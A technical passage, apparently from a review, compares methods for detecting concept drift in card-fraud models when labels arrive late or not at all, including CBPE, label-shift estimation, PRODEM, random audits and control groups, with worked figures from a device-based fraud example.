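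There is less evidence for the more specific claim that fraudsters preserve P(X) or the model's scores. Solozobov asserts that evasion leaves P(X) unchanged and that sophisticated attackers can craft payments with legitimate-looking scores, but gives no measurements for the first claim and no observed case for the second. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses real features from the online retailer Trendyol but creates the change in P(Y|X) with artificial labels.

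*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates criminals who respond to frozen accounts by splitting large transactions and making fewer of them. When the detector's threshold was fixed, this reduced its PR-AUC by 13.7%. But both responses alter features that a company could monitor, so P(X) changes even in this simulation.

None of these works measures P(X) and P(Y|X) before and after a documented change in fraudsters' tactics. The argument that feature monitors can miss such a change therefore rests mainly on the low fraud rate, which limits how far fraudsters can move P(X) whether or not they try to keep it stable. A bank with several years of labelled payments could measure how much P(Y|X) has changed over those years, using log loss and the fraud rate for each kind of payment. To learn whether evasion was the cause, it would also need its investigators' records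 of which methods criminals used and when they changed them.

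## Estimating performance without labels

A feature monitor measures how far P(X) has moved, but a fraud team mostly wants to know whether its model still catches fraud. Several methods try to work this out from unlabelled payments. Some estimate recall or accuracy, while others aim to raise an alarm only when a change harms the model. They all apply something learned from old labels to new payments, so each has to assume that something has stayed the same since those labels were collected.

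Garg and colleagues stated this requirement formally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). They proved that, without further assumptions, a model's accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the old labelled data and the new features together determine the new P(Y|X). No estimator can therefore be right under every kind of shift. The earlier example showed this with two possible months that had the same features but recalls of 90% and 10%. Assuming covariate shift or label shift can make accuracy identifiable, but the estimate is then only as reliable as the assumption.

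### Confidence-based estimation

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) takes the model's scores at face value. It needs only the scores of the new payments and the threshold for flagging them. A flagged payment with a score of 3.6% counts as 0.036 of a caught fraud and 0.964 of a false alarm. An unflagged payment with a score of 0.021% counts as 0.00021 of a missed fraud. Adding these up gives

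estimated recall = (sum of the flagged payments' scores) / (sum of all scores),

and the average score of the flagged payments is the estimated precision.

Kivimäki (2025) writes that CBPE requires only calibrated scores, while Garg and colleagues' guarantees for their own estimator hold only under strict conditions. This addresses the practical difficulty but does not refute the theorem, because the scores must be calibrated on the new payments, and a company can't check that without the labels it is waiting for.

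In the device example, the evasion moved 1,600 frauds from new devices to known ones. The scores are still 3.6% and 0.021%, so CBPE gives

caught: 48,400 × 3.6% ≈ 1,742
missed: 951,600 × 0.021% ≈ 200
estimated recall: 1,742 / (1,742 + 200) ≈ 89.7%.

The model actually catches 200 frauds and misses 1,800, a recall of 10%. Its true precision is 0.41%, compared with an estimate of 3.6%. Estimated accuracy rises from 95.16% to 95.31%, while actual accuracy falls to 95.00%.

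A confidence interval would not help. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive valid intervals for a simple version of the method, which estimates accuracy by average confidence. Such an interval allows for sampling error in calibrated scores, but not for a loss of calibration. In the device example, an approximate 95% interval for recall would run from about 88% to 91%.

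Under covariate shift the method does much better, and it can show whether recall has risen or fallen, which no feature monitor can. When payments from new devices doubled and fraud grew with them, recall rose to 95%, and CBPE also gives 95%. If payments from new devices instead halve to 25,000, with the probability of fraud on each kind of device unchanged, recall falls to 81% because a larger share of the fraud is on known devices. CBPE gives 81% here too. PSI is 0.018 for the halving and 0.037 for the doubling, so a PSI monitor would rank the harmful change below the beneficial one.

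Covariate shift can still spoil calibration if a model gives the same score to payments with different risks. Suppose a score of 1% covers two equally large groups, with fraud probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5%. The score is calibrated on average. If the riskier group grows to three quarters of these payments, the true frequency rises to 1.25%, although the fraud probability within each group has not changed.

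*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPE, a method that deals with this problem. PAPE weights the old labelled cases to resemble the new mix of features, recalibrates the scores and applies CBPE. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUC of the methods compared on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, all from US census data. The same presentation warns that PAPE may fail under concept shift, or when new cases have features that never occurred in the old data. In the device example, PAPE would still estimate recall at 89.7% after the evasion, because each score already belongs to a single kind of device and reweighting changes nothing.

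PAPE may not still be the best estimator on other data. When Kivimäki and colleagues tested the simpler average-confidence method on synthetic data under covariate shift, it beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. Neither comparison involved anyone trying to evade the model.

Solozobov calls the reliance on calibration circular because calibration deteriorates under concept shift, which is when the estimate matters most. Solozobov also writes that the estimates are then typically too high. This is true for the evasion, but estimates can also be too low. If fraud doubles to 4,000 cases and fraudsters keep their methods, precision rises to about 7%, while CBPE still estimates 3.6%. Honest customers can also cause errors. When honest customers with new phones doubled the payments from new devices and fraud stayed at 2,000 cases, true recall was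 90% and precision 1.8%, but CBPE would estimate 95% and 3.6%.

### Label-shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) start from a different assumption in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They assume label shift, under which the model's recall r and its false-alarm rate v, the share of legitimate payments that it flags, stay the same. If q′ is the share of all new payments that the model flags, then

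q′ = π′r + (1 − π′)v, so π′ = (q′ − v) / (r − v).

The company knows r and v from its old labels and can measure q′ today. The method works with any classifier whose r and v differ, even one with badly calibrated scores. With more than two classes, the method uses a set of linear equations built from the old confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class.

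In the device example, r is 90% and v is 48,200/998,000, or 4.8297%. After the evasion the model flags 4.84% of payments, which gives

π′ = (4.8400% − 4.8297%) / (90% − 4.8297%) ≈ 0.0121%.

The estimate is 121 frauds per million payments, when there are 2,000. The evasion slightly reduced the number of flagged payments, and under this assumption only a 94% fall in fraud can explain the reduction. A team that trusted the estimate would wrongly believe that fraud had fallen. It would also believe that recall was still 90%, because fixing P(X|Y) fixes recall. Label-shift estimation therefore cannot detect a fall in recall, only a change in the fraud rate and in measures that depend on it, such as precision.

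The estimate is unreliable even without evasion. With a million payments, sampling error alone gives it a standard deviation of about 250 frauds. If the share of new devices varies by 0.5 percentage points for ordinary reasons, as assumed earlier, the estimate varies by about 5,900, nearly three times the actual number of frauds. If new devices fell to 4.8% of payments, the estimate would be negative, at about minus 350 frauds.

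Here is what the two methods give for four changes, without sampling error:

| Change | Actual frauds | CBPE | Label-shift method | Actual recall | CBPE | Label-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: new-device payments double | 3,789 | 3,789 | 60,706 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Label shift: fraud doubles, same methods | 4,000 | 2,061 | 4,000 | 90% | 90.3% | 90% |
| Evasion | 2,000 | 1,943 | 121 | 10% | 89.7% | 90% |
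| Pure concept shift | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Each method is exact when its assumption holds. After the evasion, the two estimates of fraud differ by a factor of 16, so a company that computed both would learn that one of the assumptions had failed. But they differ by the same factor under covariate shift, when nothing is wrong with the model. Under pure concept shift, the two estimates are identical, and both methods misestimate recall by 80 percentage points.

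### Margin density and imitation errors

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes MD3, a detector that tracks the margin density, which is the share of cases whose classification is uncertain. It does not estimate performance. A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest gap it can find, and cases inside that gap count as uncertain. For a model that outputs probabilities, a case counts as uncertain if the two class probabilities differ by no more than a set amount. The paper's usual value is 0.5, which means scores between 25% and 75%.

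MD3 keeps a moving average of the share of cases near the classifier's boundary. It signals a possible drift when the average differs from its reference value by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, then requests labels to confirm it. Sethi and Kantardzic hope to track changes in P(Y|X) indirectly this way, assuming that a change that harms the classifier will also alter this share.

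They tried the idea on synthetic data with two features, training on 500 cases and testing on 500 altered ones. For comparison they computed the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the features have moved that ignores the classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for the support vector machine were:

| Change | Change in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
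| One feature shifts and disrupts the boundary | +19 points | +43 points | 0.33 |
| Shift away from the boundary | 0 | −4 points | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the boundary | +5 points | +42 points | 0.58 |
| Both features shift, far from the boundary | +50 points | −5 points | 0.69 |

The two shifts with a Hellinger distance of 0.58 show the advantage of MD3. The features move equally far in both, but only the shift towards the boundary raises the error rate and makes margin density jump. In the bottom row, however, margin density hardly changes, although the error rate rises by 50 points and the Hellinger distance is at its largest.

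Sethi and Kantardzic think drastic changes in all features at once are rare in practice and would leave them to other detectors. This isn't very reassuring for fraud, because a successful fraudster gets a payment into the region where the model is confident that payments are legitimate, which is far from the boundary. However, they report that on four cybersecurity datasets MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than a feature-based detector and performed comparably to one with full labels, so the changes in those datasets presumably did disturb the margin.

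In the device example, no score lies between 25% and 75%, so margin density is zero before and after every change. A fraud team could define the unsure region around its 1% threshold, wide enough to include the new-device score of 3.6%. The evasion would then reduce margin density from 5% to 4.84%. The largest setting that Sethi and Kantardzic list for their induced-drift experiments is a moving average over about 2,500 cases. At that setting, chance alone moves the average by about 0.3 points, more than the evasion would. A longer average would reduce the noise, but margin density depends only on the features, so fraudsters cannot move it by more than the fraud rate.

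Monitoring the entropy of the scores has the same weakness. The evasion lowers average entropy from 0.0139 to 0.0136 bits, so the scores look slightly more certain even though the model misses 90% of fraud.

STUDD, the student–teacher monitor by Cerqueira and colleagues mentioned earlier, assumes that the fraud model fails on unfamiliar payments, where the student also copies it badly. This is often reasonable, but it can fail when fraudsters imitate common payments, because the student can still copy the fraud model well on payments similar to those in the training data. When the device is the only feature, the student copies the fraud model perfectly, so the student's error rate stays at zero under all four changes in the table of estimates above.

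### Disagreement between equally good models

If several models fit the old data about equally well but give different answers on the new data, the old data don't show which answers are right, and the deployed model may be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases a detector called D3M on this idea.

D3M uses a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian, so it outputs a distribution over possible predictions instead of a single one. The method first draws many small samples from held-out old data. For each sample, it draws several alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each set differs from the model's main predictions, and records the largest disagreement. After deployment, D3M computes the same quantity for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded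 values.

The theory behind D3M covers two-class problems in which the label is a deterministic function of the features and that function belongs to the model class. A shift is called deteriorating if some other model meets the performance standard set for the deployed model on old data, but disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old. A lemma shows that this is equivalent to a rise in the deployed model's error under three assumptions: the labelling function stays the same, the total variation distance between old and new data is at most some κ, and the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's error on old data.

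The theory assumes a constant labelling function, which rules out concept shift, so it does not cover evasion. Its other two assumptions conflict. Two fixed models disagree on a fixed set of possible cases, and by the definition of total variation, the probability of that set can rise by at most κ. Their disagreement rate can therefore rise by 2(κ + ε) only if κ and ε are both zero, in which case nothing has changed.

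The lemma therefore holds in only one direction. If the labelling function stays the same and the deployed model's error rises, there is an alternative model whose disagreement with the deployed model also rises, namely the labelling function itself. The reverse fails, because a deployed model can be right on all the new cases while an equally good alternative is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they explain that their definition counts a shift as deteriorating if it leaves the model's performance uncertain. An alarm from D3M is best read as a sign of that uncertainty.

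D3M's detection guarantee applies to an idealised version that can search every model that fits the old data well. Given enough old and new data, this version detects a deteriorating shift with high probability if the largest possible disagreement between such models is greater on new data than on old. Otherwise, the detection rate is at most on the order of the permitted false-alarm rate, however much data there is. This is always the case when P(X) stays the same, because fixed models then disagree as much on new data as on old.

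Within these limits, the experiments show that D3M can distinguish harmful change from harmless change, which feature monitors cannot do. On images of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital, where the model performed worse, D3M raised an alarm for 99% of batches of 50 images. A detector that compares features by MMD did so for 69%. With patient records split by date, the model's performance hardly changed after 2018, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on a mixture of ages, performance fell and D3M raised the alarm.

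D3M did worse than an old-or-new classifier on heart-disease records from different hospitals. It detected the shift in 69% of batches of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, while the classifier detected it in 98%. Nguyen and colleagues name the variability between runs as a shortcoming.

The theory fits the device example poorly because the device does not determine the label, since 3.6% of payments from new devices are fraudulent and the rest are legitimate. We can still work out roughly what D3M would do. Its main prediction is the more likely class, which is "legitimate" for every payment. If the alternative predictions are drawn at random from the model's scores, they differ from the main prediction for 0.200% of payments at the start, 0.194% after the evasion and 0.379% after the covariate shift. With large enough batches, D3M would raise an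 alarm for the covariate shift but not for the evasion.

The alarm is defensible by D3M's own standard, because a model that classifies every payment as legitimate makes more errors when fraud becomes more common. But the company flags payments at a threshold of 1%, not 50%, and the covariate shift improved recall at that threshold. A fraud team would have to rebuild the method around its own threshold for the alarms to be very useful.

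### Disagreement as a sign of evasion

Solozobov suggests that models with different architectures will disagree when fraudsters change their methods, a stronger claim than any Nguyen and colleagues make. As noted earlier, disagreement between fixed models cannot reveal pure concept shift. When only the fraudsters change, the rate of disagreement can rise by at most the fraud rate.

Sethi and Kantardzic describe a version of this idea that can work, in which groups of classifiers use different features and can be checked against each other. If an attacker disguises only some of the features, classifiers that used to agree will start to disagree.

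Suppose the company has a second model that uses only location, and that in a normal month this model flags 5,000 payments that the device model lets through. If the 1,600 evading frauds come from known devices but still from unusual locations, the number rises to 6,600. This 32% increase might well stand out, even though it involves only 0.16% of all payments. It reflects a change in how device and location occur together, so P(X) has changed. A direct count of known devices in unusual locations would also reveal the change, but neither method would catch fraudsters who also disguise their location.

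Sethi and Kantardzic describe a spam filter by Chinavle and colleagues that retrains when its component classifiers agree less than usual. It also checks labelled messages from time to time, because the classifiers may still agree when a change has misled most of them at once. Fraud models trained on the same outdated labels could fail in the same way.

Disagreement between two models is much more informative when one of them was trained on newer labels. After the evasion, a model retrained on the device alone would flag nothing, so it would disagree with the old model about all 48,400 payments from new devices. But the company could train that model only after the newer labels arrived, and by then it could measure recall directly. Disagreement also does not show which model to prefer, since the retrained one has accurate probabilities but catches no fraud.

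A second model that uses additional features, such as call data for detecting phone scams, can also help. But the signal then comes from the call data, which a company can monitor without a second model.

### Detectors from two payment companies

Detectors from the payment industry face the same limit. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) describe one from American Express in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* and acknowledge that it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone. They aim to make the feature comparison more reliable on very large data, with less computation.

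The detector divides the training data, a reference set and the new data each into n batches of k cases. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a batch of new data, using MMD or another measure the company prefers. A paired t-test then checks whether the two sets of distances differ on average. The usual alternative is a permutation test, which pools the old and new data, shuffles them many times and recomputes the distance for each shuffle. For MMD with 1,000 batches of 1,000 cases, the batched version needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles.

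Tan and colleagues report that batching detected more changes than the alternatives in simulations with limited computing time. They also outline a setting in which a company that has stopped confirming drift with labels can judge new detections using its record of past detections and their outcomes. Those outcomes would make the judgement better informed, but they come from the old relationship between features and fraud.

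Batching makes a change as small as the evasion harder to detect. In a batch of 1,000 payments, the average number from new devices falls from 50 to 48.4, but the number varies by about 7 by chance. If the distance is the difference in shares, the evasion changes the average distance over 1,000 such batches by only about a fifth of its standard error. A direct comparison of the two months' totals gave a z of 5.2. Batching suits data with many features, where a direct comparison takes a lot of computation, and it would easily detect the doubling of new-device payments.

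Mastercard's method goes further and tries to predict the fraud model's mistakes. Methods of this kind train a second model on old labels to estimate how likely the first is to be wrong about each case. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) feed such estimates into a sequential test, which can run continuously while keeping false alarms under control. They report good detection under covariate shift, label shift and natural changes over time and place. The method assumes that errors are still associated with the same features as in the past. In the device example, an estimator trained before the evasion would predict that the error rate fell from 4.84% to 4.69%, when it actually rose to 5.00%.

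Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to card fraud in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. They put the wait for labels at one to six months and call it the blind period, because a model can get worse during it without anyone knowing. Solozobov discusses their method, PRODEM, but credits it to Lebichot and colleagues.

PRODEM divides past data by time. The fraud model learns from the earliest months, and a larger neural network, the meta-model, then learns from the following months to reproduce the fraud model's output and predict its errors. Because these errors come from after the fraud model's training period, the meta-model can learn how the fraud model fails as it ages. The meta-model can be as complex as necessary because it doesn't have to be fast and easy to interpret, as a model in production does.

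PRODEM uses the predicted errors to estimate the number of false alarms, the ratio of false alarms to caught frauds, and the share of fraud value that the model catches. It raises an alert if the value share falls below 75% of its baseline, or if either of the other two rises above 125% of its baseline. The published formula for the value share divides by the value of all actual fraud, which the company doesn't know during the blind period, so the company would have to use an estimate instead.

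In the device example, suppose that the meta-model finished learning before the evasion and that all payments are equally large. PRODEM counts each payment as either an error or not, which is awkward when even flagged payments are nearly all legitimate, so the estimates here add up the predicted probabilities instead:

| Ratio to baseline after the evasion | Estimated | Actual | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
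| Share of fraud value caught | 0.997 | 0.11 | below 0.75 |
| False alarms per caught fraud | 1.00 | 9.0 | above 1.25 |
| Number of false alarms | 0.968 | 1.00 | above 1.25 |

With true labels, two of the three measures would be far past their alert levels. With the meta-model's predictions, none comes close.

If the evasion instead happened during the months from which the meta-model learned, the meta-model would have learned the new fraud probabilities of 0.41% and 0.19% and would correctly estimate recall at 10%. The labels from those months would reveal the fall in recall without the meta-model. But the meta-model can also apply what it learned to later payments with a different mix of features, and identify kinds of payment that the simpler fraud model handles badly. This could be a considerable advantage for a gradual change that began before the blind period.

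Sethi and colleagues report that PRODEM detected degradation significantly better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors on two proprietary datasets from a payment network. One of them covers nine months of card payments from a large issuer, with over three million payments a month. The fraud model and the meta-model each need some of those months for training, so only a few are left for testing, and these are unlikely to include many distinct changes in fraudsters' methods. Solozobov objects that other researchers cannot obtain the data and that monthly estimates are too coarse for daily or weekly decisions. A convincing test would need documented changes in tactics that began after the meta-model's last label, because only those can show whether it detects degradation caused by new fraud and not just by fraud similar to its training data.

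## Finding the change with late and sampled labels

A fraud team needs labels to see a change in P(Y|X) that doesn't show up in the features. Some labels arrive within days and others after months, and some payments never get one. The early labels come from an unrepresentative sample of payments, so a team that treats them as representative can misjudge the change. It can often correct this by checking a few thousand more payments, chosen at random, for fraud.

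### How a payment gets its label

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, blocking rules first refuse payment requests that are plainly fraudulent. The fraud model scores the rest, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments. The investigators' verdicts are the first labels. They usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one call can label several payments, including some that the model did not flag. But if the model flags nothing on a card, investigators don't call its owner.

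Cardholders supply the next labels when they dispute a payment. These labels can arrive late because some cardholders are slow to read their statements and the paperwork takes time. The company hears nothing about most payments, so after a fixed period, such as a month, it counts every undisputed payment as genuine. A few of these are frauds that both the model and the cardholder missed, and they enter the training data with the wrong label.

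When a payment is refused, no money moves, so no customer disputes it and the company never learns whether the customer was genuine. In this system, this gap in the labels affects only the payments that the blocking rules refuse, because the model acts after authorisation. Where the model's score can lead directly to a refusal, as at Booking.com, the gap can include the payments that the model scores as riskiest.

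The wait for a label, or blind period, varies from payment to payment. It may last a few days for a reviewed alert and months for a disputed payment, and a refused payment never gets a label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simplify this by assuming that all labels except the investigators' arrive after the same number of days. They train one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combine the two predictions. They report that this works well on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years. Training the classifiers separately makes sense because the verdicts are recent but few, and older payments would far outnumber them in a single training set.

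### What the delay costs

Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, studied a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive. A new model then needs another 28 days of quality checks and manual validation before the bank can use it. In the device example, where the evasion lets through 1,600 extra frauds a month, about 2,000 would get through during those 38 days.

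Simonetto and colleagues replayed 1,093,587 transactions spanning 5.6 years to compare ways of deciding when to retrain a model, either at fixed intervals or when a drift detector raised an alarm. The model accepted or refused each transaction, not necessarily because of fraud. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

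The best schedule scored 0.5909 when the simulation ignored the delays and 0.5871 when it included them. Simonetto and colleagues also report that ignoring the delays overstates the detectors' benefit by up to 39.86%. The two results agree if the percentage refers to the gain over a model that nobody retrains, which would have scored about 0.578. The delays would then have removed a good part of a rather small gain. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions on average, so the delays would have affected about 1,100 transactions.

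Delays also changed which detector did best. With delays included, HDDM-W, a detector that tracks the model's errors and gives recent ones more weight, did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. On a public dataset of electricity prices, the same delays removed the benefit of retraining, and no schedule beat the original model. Presumably each new model was out of date by the time it went into use.

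Detecting a change a few days sooner therefore helps little if the repair takes four weeks. Investigators can respond faster by writing a new rule by hand as soon as they understand an attack. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe this as routine, but note that such rules catch only methods that investigators have already discovered.

### Why early labels mislead

Investigators give verdicts mainly on the payments with the highest scores. A team that computed recall from reviewed alerts alone would get 100% both before and after the evasion, because every fraud among those alerts is one that the model flagged.

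Customers report frauds that the model missed, but their reports take time. A customer can report a fraud on the first day, but a payment without a report may be either legitimate or a fraud that nobody has noticed yet. The fraud rate among recent payments therefore always looks too low at first.

A maturation curve corrects for this. From older payments, the company works out F(t), the share of all eventual fraud reports that come in within t days of the payment. For newer payments it then estimates

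final number of frauds = reports so far / F(t).

Suppose customers report 20% of frauds on known devices within a week and nearly all of them eventually. For a month's payments, the company counts the reports that arrive within seven days of each payment. It expects 40 such reports from known devices in a normal month and 360 after the evasion. Dividing 360 by 20% gives 1,800 missed frauds, which is the true number, and chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than about 200. With 200 frauds caught, estimated recall is 10%. Without the correction for late reports, the company would compute recall as 200/(200 + 360), or 36%.

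The company could detect this evasion within about eight days of its start, without waiting for a whole month of payments, if it counts customers' reports separately by device. A single day's payments from known devices would produce about 12 reports in their first week instead of the usual one or two.

The estimate can be too low because F(t) comes from old frauds, and victims of a new kind of fraud may take longer to notice. If only 5% of the 1,600 evading frauds lead to a report within a week, the company gets 120 reports, estimates 600 missed frauds and puts recall at 25%. If none do, it gets the usual 40 reports and sees nothing wrong. Slow scams, such as romance fraud, come close to this. The estimate can also be too high. If a new button in the bank's app doubled the share of frauds that customers report in the first week, the estimate of missed frauds would double even though fraud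 had not changed. A new rule about what counts as fraud would also change F(t).

The company can check the curve by comparing each early estimate with the number of reports that eventually come in. But it has to wait for the slowest reports to do this, so the early estimates shorten the blind period only if customers' reporting habits are stable.

### What reviewed alerts can show

Reviewed alerts are the quickest source of evidence. In the device example, if investigators checked 500 randomly chosen alerts, they would normally find about 18 frauds (500 × 3.6%). After the evasion, they would find about 2 (500 × 0.41%).

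Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. If the company raises an alarm when 500 alerts contain eight frauds or fewer, the false-alarm rate is about 0.7%, and the company would miss the evasion less than one time in a thousand. The model raises roughly 1,670 alerts a day, so only the number of calls investigators can make limits how quickly the company can detect the evasion.

A drop from 18 to 2 could also mean that fraud has fallen. Suppose police break up a gang and fraud falls by eight ninths on both kinds of device, leaving 200 frauds on new devices and about 22 on known ones. The investigators would also find two frauds among 500 alerts, but recall would still be 90%, whereas after the evasion it is 10%. Reviewing more alerts would not distinguish the two situations, because they differ only in payments that nobody reviews.

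### Auditing accepted payments at random

To tell the two apart, the company can audit payments that the model accepted. It picks 3,000 payments from known devices at random and establishes whether each was fraudulent, perhaps by contacting the customer. These are the expected numbers of frauds:

| | No change | Evasion | Fraud falls by eight ninths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 reviewed alerts | 18 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
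| 3,000 audited payments from known devices | 0.63 | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| Recall | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Let the company raise an alarm if the audit finds three or more frauds. If the number of frauds follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the probability of an alarm is

1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2).

With λ = 0.63, the probability of an alarm is about 2.6%, so a monthly audit would give a false alarm about once every three years. With λ = 5.7, it is about 92%, which is the audit's power, or its probability of detecting the evasion. A smaller audit of 1,000 payments, with an alarm at two frauds, has a false-alarm rate of 1.9% but a power of only 56%.

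The Poisson assumption is safe if the company draws individual payments at random from the whole month. It would fail if the company picked customers at random and audited all their payments, because a thief with one stolen card may make several payments. Frauds would then cluster, and finding three in one audit would be weaker evidence of a change.

Accurate labels matter more. If one customer in a thousand fails to recognise a genuine payment and calls it fraud, the audit wrongly counts three more payments as fraud on average, and its false-alarm rate rises from 2.6% to about 70%. Labelling frauds as genuine reduces the audit's power. A victim who still believes in an investment scam will confirm that the payment was genuine. If half the victims do so, the audit finds about 2.8 frauds after the evasion instead of 5.7, and its power falls to 54%. Investigators would need to look further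 into every payment that a customer disowns, and ask customers about more than whether they made the payment.

The audit and the reviewed alerts can also provide an estimate of recall. Let qᵢ be the probability that the company chose payment i for labelling, and let yᵢ be 1 if it was fraudulent and 0 if not. Then

estimated number of frauds = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled payments. After the evasion there are 48,400 alerts and 951,600 accepted payments, so each fraud among the 500 reviewed alerts counts for about 97, and each fraud in the audit for about 317. On average this gives the true figures of 200 caught and 1,800 missed.

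A single audit is imprecise. If it found six frauds, a 95% interval for the number missed would run from about 700 to 4,100. With the number of caught frauds fixed at 200, recall would lie between roughly 5% and 22%, which still rules out 90%.

### Declined payments and the control group

The calculations so far assume that investigators can label the flagged payments. Now suppose that the company declines every payment from a new device. Nobody reports the frauds it stops, so it no longer knows how much fraud it catches. It still sees reported frauds on known devices rise from 200 to 1,800. This could be the evasion, or it could be additional fraud on known devices while the company still blocks 1,800 attempts on new ones. Recall would be 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

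A control group can settle the question. The company accepts a small random share of the payments it would otherwise decline and waits to see which turn out to be fraudulent. A 1% share is 500 payments a month, of which about 18 are normally fraudulent. If only two are, fraudsters have largely stopped using new devices. Each payment in the group stands for 100 declined ones, both in estimates of recall and in the training data for the next model. Without the group, that training data would contain no payments from new devices.

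This costs the company about £2,400 a month, from 18 frauds at £132 each, the average loss that UK Finance reported for stolen cards used remotely in 2025. But the company also avoids turning away 482 genuine customers. If a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, as in the earlier example with a 1% threshold, the frauds cost as much as 1,782 false alarms. Subtracting the 482 false alarms avoided leaves a net cost equal to 1,300 false alarms.

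After the evasion, the group contains about 484 payments, of which two are fraudulent. Accepting them all lets through the two frauds, which cost as much as 198 false alarms, but avoids 482 false alarms. Accepting these payments is now cheaper than declining them, which is a sign that the rule no longer makes sense.

The choice must be random. If staff admit only the declined payments that look harmless, the company learns how often staff are right about those payments but little about the rest. A company can limit its losses by keeping very large payments out of the group, but then it learns nothing about fraud among them. Results from the group also take longer than those from reviewed alerts, because the company has to wait for customers to report fraud, and the early results need the same maturation-curve correction.

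### Standard detectors with few labels

Many drift detectors monitor a model's errors and are designed to receive a label immediately after each prediction. In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, Alencar, Cassales and colleagues tested 16 detector configurations with late or missing labels. They generated streams of 100,000 cases, each with four changes. In one experiment every label came late, by up to 10,000 cases, and in another 99% of the labels never came.

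Most of the detectors still found the changes when labels arrived late, although some raised many extra alarms. The results were much worse when 99% of the labels were missing. On one of the seven kinds of stream, with abrupt changes, 11 of the 16 configurations typically missed all four changes. Only one detector, a rank test on small windows, typically found all four on every stream, but it raised more than 1,000 alarms per stream, so some were bound to fall near the real changes.

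The contrast is plausible, since late labels eventually provide the same evidence and missing labels never do. This suggests that a fraud detector designed for complete labels will not do well on a small sample of them. The two approaches below instead involve choosing which cases to label.

### Requesting labels only after an alarm

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses two tests in sequence to reduce the number of labels needed. The first test uses no labels. If it signals a possible change, the system requests labels for the cases around that point, and a second test confirms or rejects the alarm.

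They built two versions. The first tracks the classifier's average uncertainty and raises an alarm when it increases. To check an alarm, it trains a new classifier on the labelled cases from one side of the suspected change and tests it on the other side, then does the reverse. It confirms the change if either error is unusually large compared with the errors from random splits of the same cases. The second version runs a KS test on each feature and checks an alarm with a KS test on that feature and the label together.

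The first version used 13% to 35% of the labels on seven artificial datasets. On most of the datasets where both could run, it roughly matched or beat DDM, a common detector that needs every label. On a stream of messages called USENET1, it found every change with 31% of the labels, while DDM found three quarters of them.

The eighth artificial dataset, 4CR, matters most for fraud because P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Both versions of the system requested no labels and detected nothing. The first test uses no labels, and the second can only remove false alarms, so the system cannot catch a change that the first test misses. Detectors with all the labels scored between 0.86 and 0.98 out of 1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and conclude that reliable detection in this case requires enough true labels.

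After the evasion in the device example, the fraud model's average uncertainty falls slightly, so the first version would not react. Even if something else triggered an alarm, the second test would probably reject it, because a new classifier that minimises errors would classify every payment as legitimate and have an error rate of 0.2% both before and after the change. The number of labels is also a problem, because each check requests twice as many as the initial classifier needed for training.

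### Labelling a few cases from every cluster

The detector CDSeer requests labels whether or not anything looks unusual. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed it with the telecommunications company Ericsson for cases in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. It works in five steps:

1. Group the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar cases.
2. Ask experts to label one case from each cluster, and keep the 15 most recent labels.
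3. Spread these labels to the other cases in the window, on the assumption that similar cases share a label.
4. Train a second model, called the inspector, on the result.
5. Compare the inspector's predictions with those of the model in use, and raise an alarm if they start to disagree more often.

The inspector learns from new labels, so it can respond to a change that doesn't affect the features. In the main tests, CDSeer needed labels for only 0.6% to 0.8% of cases. The results below compare it, on three datasets with no change in P(X), with ECHO, an earlier detector that requests labels when its classifier has low confidence. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes detected.

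| Dataset | CDSeer: precision, recall | CDSeer: labels used | ECHO: precision, recall | ECHO: labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson router data | 71%, 100% | 0.6% | 14%, 100% | 48% |
| SEA (artificial) | 62%, 80% | 0.6% | 50%, 50% | 100% |
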